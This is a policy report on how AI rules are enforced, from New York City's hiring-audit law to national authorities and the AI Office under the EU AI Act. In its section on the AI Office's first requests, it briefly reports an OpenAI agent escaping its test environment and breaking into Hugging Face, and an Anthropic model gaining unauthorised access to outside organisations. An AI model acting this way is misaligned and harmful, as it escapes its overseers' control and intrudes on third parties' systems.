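DCWP's rules narrow the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a person.

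If a manager at the haulage company reads only the top 15 of 300 CVs, the ranking alone rejects the other 285, so the law almost certainly applies. The law would not apply to a competitor that bought the same software but read all 300 CVs and gave the ranking no more weight than work experience. Nobody outside the two firms can see this difference, and it could disappear whenever the competitor's manager is busy and reads only the top 15.

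Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. It does not have to register its hiring tool, tell the city that it considers itself exempt, or give reasons. *Null Compliance* points out that the law also provides no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion.

### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers might. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list of mainly firms that hired Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

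The researchers collected audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. Only 11 employers had published both. The employers studied recruit graduates for professional jobs, and many are probably large enough to have a legal department, so small employers are unlikely to have done better.

But a missing report does not prove a breach. The researchers list seven possible explanations and call the resulting uncertainty *null compliance*. The table adds what each explanation would mean under the law.

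| Why a search finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the rules cover the tool |
| It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it is wrong |
| It uses one and is still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit and keeps the results private | Yes |
| It tells applicants by email or post | Not for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
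| It has published the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

The study did not cover notices sent by email, because the students did not apply for any of the jobs. It also took place only a few months after enforcement began, when it was more plausible that firms were still looking for an auditor.

Nobody can calculate how many employers break the law unless they know how many use covered tools. The students found that 14 of the 267 employers with New York jobs had published a report, which is consistent with very different rates of compliance. If 10% of the 267 used a covered tool, the law would apply to about 27 firms, and roughly half would be complying. If 50% used one, about 120 firms would be breaking the law and only one in ten would be complying.

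Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the firms on the researchers' behalf and got 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said that the law didn't apply to it. Some may well have been right. One firm said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing any public document.

Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer withdrew a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two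 groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

### The state's audit of the enforcers

The students could only see what employers had published, but the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, could examine the enforcement agency itself. The Comptroller's office reviewed DCWP's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in findings published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

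DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in those two years, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports. Europe's data protection authorities, by contrast, struggle with too many complaints.

Part of the reason was 311, the city's general helpline. When the state's auditors made test calls to it, 75% never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

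Better call routing would not remove the main obstacle. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

DCWP also checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods they used, and where the companies had posted the results. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help.

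If all 17 were real breaches, DCWP recognised about 6% of them. The invented example of hiring software assumed that officials would spot half. The true figure for *v* may be much higher, because the 17 were only potential violations and auditors looking for weaknesses in an agency may count doubtful cases. But officials could read these public documents at their desks, which should have made the task easier than inspecting a firm.

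Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had compiled lists of employers that had already published an audit, and the 32 companies came from those lists. Every company DCWP checked had therefore done at least part of what the law requires. The check could not detect employers that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the most serious way to break this law. The Cornell study found no audit report for 373 of 391 employers, and neither DCWP nor the Comptroller systematically examined such employers.

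This also gives employers a bad incentive, because a firm that published a flawed audit could end up on the agency's list while a firm that ignored the law stayed off it.

By a rough calculation, a firm that published nothing had little reason to fear a penalty. If 2,000 employers in the city used covered software without an audit, two complaints in two years would put *c* at 0.05% a year, and *i* would be close to zero for firms that had published nothing. Even if officials confirmed every breach and always imposed the theoretical maximum of $547,500, the expected penalty would be about $274 a year. An independent audit almost certainly costs far more.

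### Why the agency did so little

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach", but the events listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page all date from May 2023, before enforcement began, and the state's auditors found that the agency had done little outreach.

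Sources disagree about DCWP's powers. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text sets penalties and lets the city's lawyers go to court, but it neither describes nor forbids investigations. DCWP's check of the 32 companies shows that it can at least start from public documents without a complaint. It would need stronger powers to make a silent employer explain how much weight it gives a ranking. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the commissioner can issue subpoenas, although the firm discusses them mainly in connection with consumer protection.

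DCWP was also unwilling to make some of the changes the auditors recommended. In its reply to the audit, it said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, yearly checks on whether audits were up to date, and more use of technical experts. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might review some of them.

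These refusals undermine the agency's main defence. Few complaints can mean that few employers break the law, or that applicants don't know enough to complain, and DCWP declined to do the research that would have shown which was true. The argument about resources is stronger, since a city agency with no AI specialists cannot question thousands of employers about their hiring. But it could have written to the employers in the Cornell sample that had no report and asked whether they used a covered tool, which would have taken one person a few weeks.

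### New York since the audit

The agency has changed more since then than its reply suggested. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer and competition regulator, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The agency's budget for the 2027 financial year is about $78.5 million. In May 2026 it had 409 employees and approval for 561, the most in its history (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Those 409 employees are about a hundred more than France's data protection authority has. But DCWP also licenses more than 45,000 businesses and enforces rules on delivery pay, working hours, time off and debt collection.

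Levine told the council that the first new staff would work on implementing major new laws. He listed settlements over delivery workers' pay, shift schedules and restaurant fees, and did not mention the hiring law. A new data division has helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Investigators can settle the claims of many workers by analysing one company's pay records. If a thousand firms used unaudited hiring software, investigators would need a separate case against each firm, and each case would be worth little.

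Levine may also have doubts about the design of the law. In an April 2026 speech about personalised prices and wages, he rejected the idea that more disclosure can correct large imbalances of power and called instead for clear limits and vigorous enforcement (Levine (2026), in *Remarks as Prepared*). Local Law 144 relies on disclosure and sets no limit on bias. However, he was not discussing hiring software, and he could enforce the law even if he disagreed with its design.

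There are signs of more interest in AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the commissioner's strategy, set out in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though law firms sell such advice and tend to expect stricter enforcement. A case against an employer that had published nothing would be the clearest sign of a change.

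A bill that City Council member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online complaints portal and public outreach. Hoodline reported that month that the bill had seven sponsors. The office could recommend enforcement but not issue fines. It would probably bring in more complaints, but employers could still decide that they were exempt. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

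### How state laws assign enforcement

American states are passing rules on automated decisions, but few have copied New York City's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two recent laws.

Illinois added AI to its Human Rights Act. Since 1 January 2026, an employer violates civil rights if it uses AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect, or if it fails to notify employees that it uses AI this way. The act covers employers with even one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year, so the haulage company would not be exempt because of its size. It would also be harder for the company to avoid the ban by giving the ranking a little less weight, because the ban depends on the software's effect.

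People who suspect discrimination in Illinois file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and can later sue. That department has the experience with discrimination that DCWP lacked, and a worker can pursue a case even if officials have other priorities. But Illinois requires no audit or published summary, so outsiders have even less to check than in New York. The department must write rules on when and how employers give notice, but by June 2026 it had postponed them.

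Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, requires written notice to applicants and employees, including the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the data it uses. The trade name could greatly help enforcement, because it is a detail requested on New York's complaint form and would let officials link complaints about the same product. Employers must give notice only if the software's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, which again leaves them room to judge whether notice is required. The law does not require bias audits, but courts may consider an employer's testing when they decide discrimination claims. Employers that fear lawsuits therefore have some reason to test their software even without inspections.

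Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed broader AI laws. As first passed, both left enforcement to the state attorney general alone and gave individuals no right to sue. Colorado's legislature postponed its law before it took effect. An attorney general can demand documents and take large companies to court, but the office also handles fraud, consumer cases and much else, so it is likely to pursue a few prominent targets.

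The Texas law as passed has another weakness against small deployers. The attorney general must notify a firm of a violation and give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. This is fair to a firm that didn't know the rules, but a firm that waits for the notice and then complies pays no penalty. F is zero for that firm, so raising the detection rate would not give it a financial reason to comply earlier.

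## National authorities under the EU AI Act in 2026

New York City assigned enforcement of its AI hiring law to an agency with no AI specialists and no new money for the job. EU lawmakers tried to prevent that by requiring governments to give their AI Act authorities adequate resources, but most governments missed the August 2025 deadline to name those authorities.

### How many countries are ready

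The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, keeps a table of each country's authorities. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had formally named both a market surveillance authority and a *notifying authority*, which approves the outside assessors that some products need. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more had a bill under way, had made an announcement or had appointed one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed no authority.

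Germany's law entered into force on 29 July, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks. With Germany, at least ten countries have such a law. The number in December is probably a little higher, because several parliaments were working on bills in the summer. Poland's lower house, for example, passed one on 11 June.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the 2025 deadline, 13 governments had not announced any authority and 21 had not submitted a law. Five of those 13 still had no authority eleven months later. The study attributes the delays to ordinary politics. French officials reportedly spent months dividing the work among existing regulators, Luxembourg's parliament had not finished with a bill that the government sent it in good time, and Germany held an early election.

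Denmark can be counted as ready for the AI Act, but it still has a gap in supervision. A Danish law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the Court Administration as market surveillance authorities. Yet on 6 August 2026, four days after the Act's transparency duties took effect, the responsible ministry said it was still working on appointing supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government's bill had lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The 2025 law probably covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time, such as the banned practices, which would explain the gap. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that people who spot an unlabelled deepfake have no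 real way to complain. The Danish business federation also objected, because companies cannot postpone their own compliance until parliament returns.

The figure commentators quote most often, eight of 27 member states with contact points, is a poor measure of readiness. It comes from a European Commission list, which in April 2026 marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final national adoption. The list left out Denmark, Finland and Hungary, which had already named their contact points, but included Latvia, where two months later there was only a ministry report recommending who should do the work.

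### What the Act can do about a late government

If a country names no authority, the Commission may open an infringement procedure, which starts with a formal letter, continues with a reasoned opinion and can end in the EU's Court of Justice. The Court can fine the country only if it ignores a first judgment, so a government that names its authority within a couple of years faces little risk of a fine.

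Underfunding is harder to prove than a missing authority, because a government can always argue that it has enough staff for the cases received so far. Governments must report on their authorities' funding and staff every two years. The first reports were due in August 2025, when most governments had no authority to report on, and the next are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties for hiring begin. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states coordinate, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them.

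### Two thousand authorities

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, takes its figure from the Commission's lists of authorities that check products. EU countries have long had regulators for 38 categories of goods, including toys, lifts, medical devices and fertilisers, and many of these are regional offices. The AI Act makes the existing regulator responsible when one of its products contains AI, so the figure doesn't show that governments have done far more than the Act requires. CMS's examples of these authorities include the Greek recycling agency and the economic inspectorate on Madeira.

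These offices existed before the AI Act, so their number does not show that anyone has hired or trained staff for it. Most of them do not oversee software that ranks job applicants, which is not part of a regulated product. For listed uses such as hiring, credit and education, a government usually has to decide who is responsible, and many had not done so.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database of 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Ireland alone has named 15, so the database probably lists mainly the leading bodies elsewhere. It also includes some that no law has yet appointed, such as the expected Austrian and Belgian regulators.

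All 27 countries have met one duty, to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. CMS counts 208 of them. Listing them was easy because they already existed. These bodies may demand the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough, they may ask the market surveillance authority to test the system, but they can't do this in a country that has no such authority.

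### Four national designs

Spain, Italy, Germany and Ireland have each answered the question of who should do the work differently.

| Country | Who leads | Who else takes part | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA, an agency founded in 2023 just to supervise AI | Sector regulators | Bill dividing the tasks still a draft in June 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | The central bank and the regulators for the stock market and insurance | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |
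| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | The financial supervisor, media regulators and the federal states' product inspectors | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Ireland | No single body; the enterprise minister is the contact point | 15 existing bodies share market surveillance | Ministerial order of 2025; central AI office planned for August 2026 |

Spain set up its AI agency, AESIA, before passing the law that would assign enforcement duties. Under the draft law that CMS describes, AESIA would enforce most of the bans, the transparency duties and the high-risk rules for five groups of uses, including hiring. A job applicant in Spain would then have one obvious place to complain. Until parliament passes the bill, the division of tasks between AESIA and the other regulators remains unsettled.

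Italy gave the main role to cybersecurity specialists. They should be able to read technical documentation, but they have less reason to know how employers treat job applicants. Italy's data protection authority has that kind of experience but did not get the main role.

Ireland's government said in September 2025 that it was one of the few fully prepared to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). It had named its authorities on time, which most governments had not done. But a ministerial order that adds a task to 15 existing bodies does not ensure that they have the resources to carry it out. One Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, was asking for a third more money that same year, partly because of AI.

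Some countries have put ministers in charge of enforcement. Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. The Act requires these authorities to work independently and without bias, but a minister whose job is to help companies grow may be reluctant to fine them.

Cabas Arráiz counts 20 of the 30 countries as spreading the work among several regulators and eight as concentrating it. The two groups are not clearly distinct. The database puts the Netherlands among the eight, but a Dutch bill of April 2026 would divide the work among ten sector regulators. It also includes Germany, although several German authorities will supervise AI.

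### What Germany expects to need

The German government's March 2026 bill to implement the Act, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), includes an unusually detailed estimate of staff and costs. The Bundesnetzagentur would get 43 posts and about €13.5 million a year. Almost half of the money, €6.3 million, would go on running IT systems, connecting to the EU's database of high-risk systems and operating a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can try out new AI products under the regulator's guidance.

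The bill also gives the working time for each task in minutes. Five posts at another federal institute correspond to 480,000 minutes a year, so one post is 96,000 minutes, or 1,600 hours. Dividing each task's minutes by 96,000 shows how the government expects the 43 people to spend their time.

| Task at the Bundesnetzagentur | Posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 |
| Complaints | 5.8 |
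| Tests of high-risk AI systems | 5.8 |
| Helping and coordinating other authorities | 4.0 |
| Regulatory sandbox | 3.3 |
| Other support for innovation | 1.9 |
| Contact point for the EU and the public | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Approving outside assessors | 1.0 |

About ten of the 43 posts are for support work such as personnel, purchasing and press relations. If each task is assigned its share of these posts, market surveillance has about 14 specialists for the whole country. Of the agency's 33 specialist posts, 23 are in the senior grade, which normally requires a master's degree, but both lawyers and computer scientists can fill them.

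Those 14 specialists would supervise AI in fields including hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and enforce the bans and transparency duties there. If the people working on surveillance and fines only carried out inspections, at the pace of France's data protection authority, they would complete about 115 a year. If half of these concerned hiring software and 10,000 German firms used it, *i*, the yearly chance of a planned inspection, would be just under 0.6%, close to the 0.5% in the invented example. Germany is the EU's largest economy, so the number of firms is probably higher, which would make the chance lower.

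Other authorities would get more people than the Bundesnetzagentur for narrower tasks. By the same conversion, the financial supervisor, BaFin, expects AI market surveillance to take the time of almost 20 people, though it deals with a known list of licensed companies. The product inspectors of the 16 federal states expect to need about 172 people, a figure the government extrapolated from states that do 76.5% of the work.

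Germany plans almost ten times as many people for AI inside machines, farm equipment and other goods as for the agency that will supervise hiring software, even though the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products start eight months after those for hiring. Some imbalance is reasonable, because machines injure people and physically checking one takes time. But inspectors who examine machines will not come across a haulage company's hiring software.

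All of these figures are estimates of need, and the number of posts actually created depends on later budgets. The government admits that its estimates are uncertain, partly because the authorities had no comparable earlier task to go by. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that the committee in charge of the bill had not discussed the costs, although the budget committee had also examined the text.

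The committee added two reviews. The government must complete the first within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. That is only eight weeks after the hiring duties begin, so the review will contain almost nothing about how employers behave. The second is due by July 2029 and must take account of the authorities' views on their own resources.

Germany has said more about helping companies comply than about catching violations. The Bundesnetzagentur's president, Klaus Müller, called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem", and its AI service desk helps small firms work out which rules apply to them. The committee wanted the agency to develop indicators for the quality of its advice, but did not ask for indicators for inspections. A regulator that measures only its advice has a reason to give more advice. Advice probably does more than the remote prospect of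 a fine for a firm that has never heard of Article 26, but it does nothing about a firm that knows the rules and ignores them.

### Specialists or sector regulators

The main argument for spreading enforcement across sector regulators is that they already know their companies. A financial supervisor has files on every bank, visits them regularly and understands how lending works. CMS argues that regulating banking now requires regulating the AI that banks use. Companies also keep dealing with officials they know, and governments avoid creating a new authority, which would take years. The German government considered a single authority for all AI systems but rejected it mainly for lack of time.

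However, there are too few AI specialists for all the authorities. In the same bill, the German government argues against giving part of the work to the data protection commissioner because several authorities would then compete for specialists and each would have to build up its own expertise. The same argument applies to the product inspectors of the 16 federal states, whom the bill does put in charge. The government's remedy is a centre with four posts at the Bundesnetzagentur to advise the other authorities. Even this centre would have to hire outside experts, since its own staff often know AI broadly but lack expertise in particular fields. The TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement by the German association of testing companies, welcomed the concentration of work at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for strong supervision soon. The association has an interest in strict checks because its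 members would earn money from careful manufacturers.

Responsibility can also be hard to follow. Suppose a German vendor sells the same CV software to the haulage company, a bank and a town hall. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the haulage company's use of it and also the bank's, because BaFin is responsible only for AI directly connected with financial business, such as credit scoring. An authority chosen by the federal state supervises the town hall's use. All three employers also answer to a data protection authority for how they handle the CVs. An applicant to all three could need several officials to look into one ranking.

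The bill makes an exception for the federal tax administration. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects the tax administration of breaking the AI Act, it may act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the case passes to the finance ministry, which would then be judging an administration it is responsible for. The government justifies the exception by the need to protect tax secrecy and the work of the tax offices.

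With so many authorities, different readings of the same rule are likely. CMS expects contradictions for at least the first few years, despite the AI Board and the Commission's guidelines. Thibault Schrepel, who mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021, argues in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026) that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

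The argument that regulators already know the firms they supervise is weaker for deployers scattered across many industries than it is for banks. No sector regulator tracks how haulage companies choose their office staff. Labour inspectors come closest, because they visit ordinary employers about working hours and safety. The authorities CMS examined include at least one labour inspection office, in northern Finland.

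How much labour inspectors could add depends on how many breaches they can recognise. In the earlier example, 4,000 of 10,000 firms break the rules. A specialist team that inspects 100 firms at random and recognises 80% of breaches finds 32. Suppose labour inspectors ask about hiring software at 500 firms they are visiting for other reasons, and recognise only one breach in ten. They find 20, at very little extra cost. They could help more by giving the specialists the names of firms whose answers worried them. If 70% of those firms broke the rules, the specialists' 100 inspections would find 56 breaches instead of 32. The percentages are made up, but the gain comes from using the inspectors to find suspicious firms and the specialists to examine them. This helps only if officials pass the names on, and they may not. New York's consumer agency, for example, never asked its city's technology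 office for help.

### The first cases

National authorities can already enforce the bans and the transparency duties. A complaint about software that reads employees' emotions could lead to a fine today if the country has an authority that can impose one. The duties on CV software are still a year away, so there could be few cases about hiring in 2026 even if every authority were fully staffed.

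Member states shared their experience with market surveillance and banned practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk names no country, company or fine. The discussion suggests that some authorities have started work, though it could equally have been about how to organise that work.

In Germany, people have been able to complain to the Bundesnetzagentur since 29 July. The agency checks which authority is responsible, passes the complaint on where necessary and informs the complainant. Six people are enough for this at first. If each handled as many complaints as an employee in the French data protection authority's complaints directorate, the six could deal with about 2,600 a year.

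The harder task is getting useful complaints. The parliamentary committee asked for a form that is easy to use but produces "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" complaints. Such a form would spare the agency some of the complaint volume that has overwhelmed data protection authorities, but it could also repeat New York's mistake of asking for details that rejected applicants rarely have. If the form asked only for the employer's name and the application date, officials could find out the rest.

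From 2 December 2027, authorities will learn about some deployers without receiving a complaint, because organisations that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment will also have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission published a draft template in November 2026 and plans to turn it into an online tool. An authority could then compare the notifications with a list of licensed banks and write to those that have sent nothing. It would first have to ask which of them use AI to score loan applicants, but this would take only a short letter because the banks' addresses are known. The authority would not learn about the haulage company this way, because the company is exempt from the assessment.

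## The EU AI Office and control through model providers

Germany's 14 market surveillance specialists will never visit most of the firms that use hiring software, but they may not need to. Much AI software runs on language models from a few companies. If those companies, and the vendors that build on their models, add safeguards before small firms buy the software, regulators can reach thousands of deployers by supervising a few dozen suppliers.

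Control through providers is the best answer to the worry that deployers are too numerous to inspect, because it could reach many more firms. If 4,000 of 10,000 firms fail to tell applicants about their hiring software, fifty random inspections would find about 20 of them at best. If the vendors serving 7,000 of the firms added the notice to their application forms by default, and nine in ten customers left it on, about 2,500 of the 4,000 would start to comply without an inspection. These figures are illustrative, but the gap would still be large if they changed a lot.

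The vendors in this example deal directly with employers. The companies that train the underlying models are usually one step further from employers, and they have their own regulator.

### What the AI Office can do

A *general-purpose AI model*, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks and serve as a component of other companies' products. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The most advanced models may pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. Their providers must also assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents.

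These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The EU AI Office's powers increase in severity, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office can demand documents and information from any provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then order the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the EU market. Before giving such an order, it may hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can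 make any promises the provider makes in it legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 101 of the Act sets only this one maximum, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for these two violations.

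The Commission imposes these fines itself, so it does not have to wait for 27 national authorities to agree. Companies can still challenge its decisions in court, and a provider facing a recall of its main product would almost certainly do so.

### How many people supervise how many companies

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the AI safety team.

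Most of the safety team's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). This expertise gives the team an advantage over the data protection authorities that are short of IT experts.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the new staff as if they were about to start work. In November 2025, the AI Office was planning to hire 53 people, some of whom would run a regulatory sandbox (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

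Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The comparable figure today is the 38 or 72 people who do this work, not the 145 in the whole office. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) attributes the recommendation to an open letter to the Commission, probably by mistake. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed the open letter of that summer, says the letter instead asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed it.

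Nobody has published a full count of the providers. In August the office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not already supplied the information, so the total must be higher. If there are 50 providers, the two teams have 1.4 employees for each. If half of Germany's 14 specialists worked on hiring software and 10,000 German firms used it, each specialist would be responsible for about 1,400 firms. The AI Office would then have about 2,000 times as many staff per supervised organisation as Germany would for hiring software.

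This comparison overstates the AI Office's capacity, because the 72 people also write guidance and enforce other parts of the Act, and because supervising one developer of advanced models takes far more work than supervising a haulage company. Ireland's authority needed more than three years to investigate a single question about TikTok. If ten developers are at the frontier, the safety team has fewer than four people for each, to cover risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons.

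The AI Office knows the main companies by name and can write to all of them in a week, so in the detection formula *i* is close to 1. It is harder to raise *v*, the chance that officials recognise a breach in a system that its own developers do not fully understand. That takes specialists, who are expensive, and the office competes for them with better-funded bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and at least two of the office's employees moved there in 2025.

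### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The figure of more than 30 companies refers to requests about copyright, though press reports often describe them as safety questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the office wrote to companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

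The office sent separate safety questions to some of the most advanced developers, asking how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not say how many companies received the questions, but she said the office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

By October, the office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen said that it had sent both companies information requests, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays from Euronews. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

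Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which leaves the Hugging Face break-in in a grey area. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may have little power over such incidents.

The Commission also moved quickly on the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for very large platforms in August 2023, though none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the open letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

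Supervising a few large companies also draws political resistance from governments that would not react to a fine on a haulage company. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

### One chatbot, two supervisors

The Digital Omnibus on AI extended the AI Office's enforcement of the Act beyond models to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems and remain responsible for supervising the firms that use AI.

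| Situation | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A developer fails to document its general-purpose model | AI Office |
| The same developer's chatbot doesn't tell people that it is a machine | AI Office |
| A vendor sells faulty CV software that runs on another company's model | National authority |
| A developer sells faulty CV software that runs on its own model | AI Office |
| The haulage company lets any of this software reject people without review | National authority |
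| An EU institution uses AI unlawfully | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The same fault in two CV products can therefore be a matter for the AI Office or for a national authority, depending on who trained the model. An applicant has no way of knowing which. The AI Office's online complaint tool accepts complaints only about providers of the systems that the office supervises, so it does not cover a complaint about the haulage company.

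The split in supervision causes the most trouble when an employee pastes applicants' CVs into a general chatbot. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The haulage company, which has turned the chatbot into a hiring tool, answers to its national authority. That authority is responsible for dealing with the breach but cannot see into the chatbot, and only OpenAI could see the CVs arrive.

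Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to make it harder to tell which authority should act, because an agent can handle hiring one day and accounts the next. That uncertainty could delay intervention.

### What a supplier can do for a small firm

Defaults are the most useful tool because they work even for firms that have never heard of Article 26. A vendor can put the notice to applicants in the form, keep the logs on its own servers for six months, and ask the manager to open an application before she confirms a rejection. The haulage company would then meet several of its duties by leaving the defaults unchanged.

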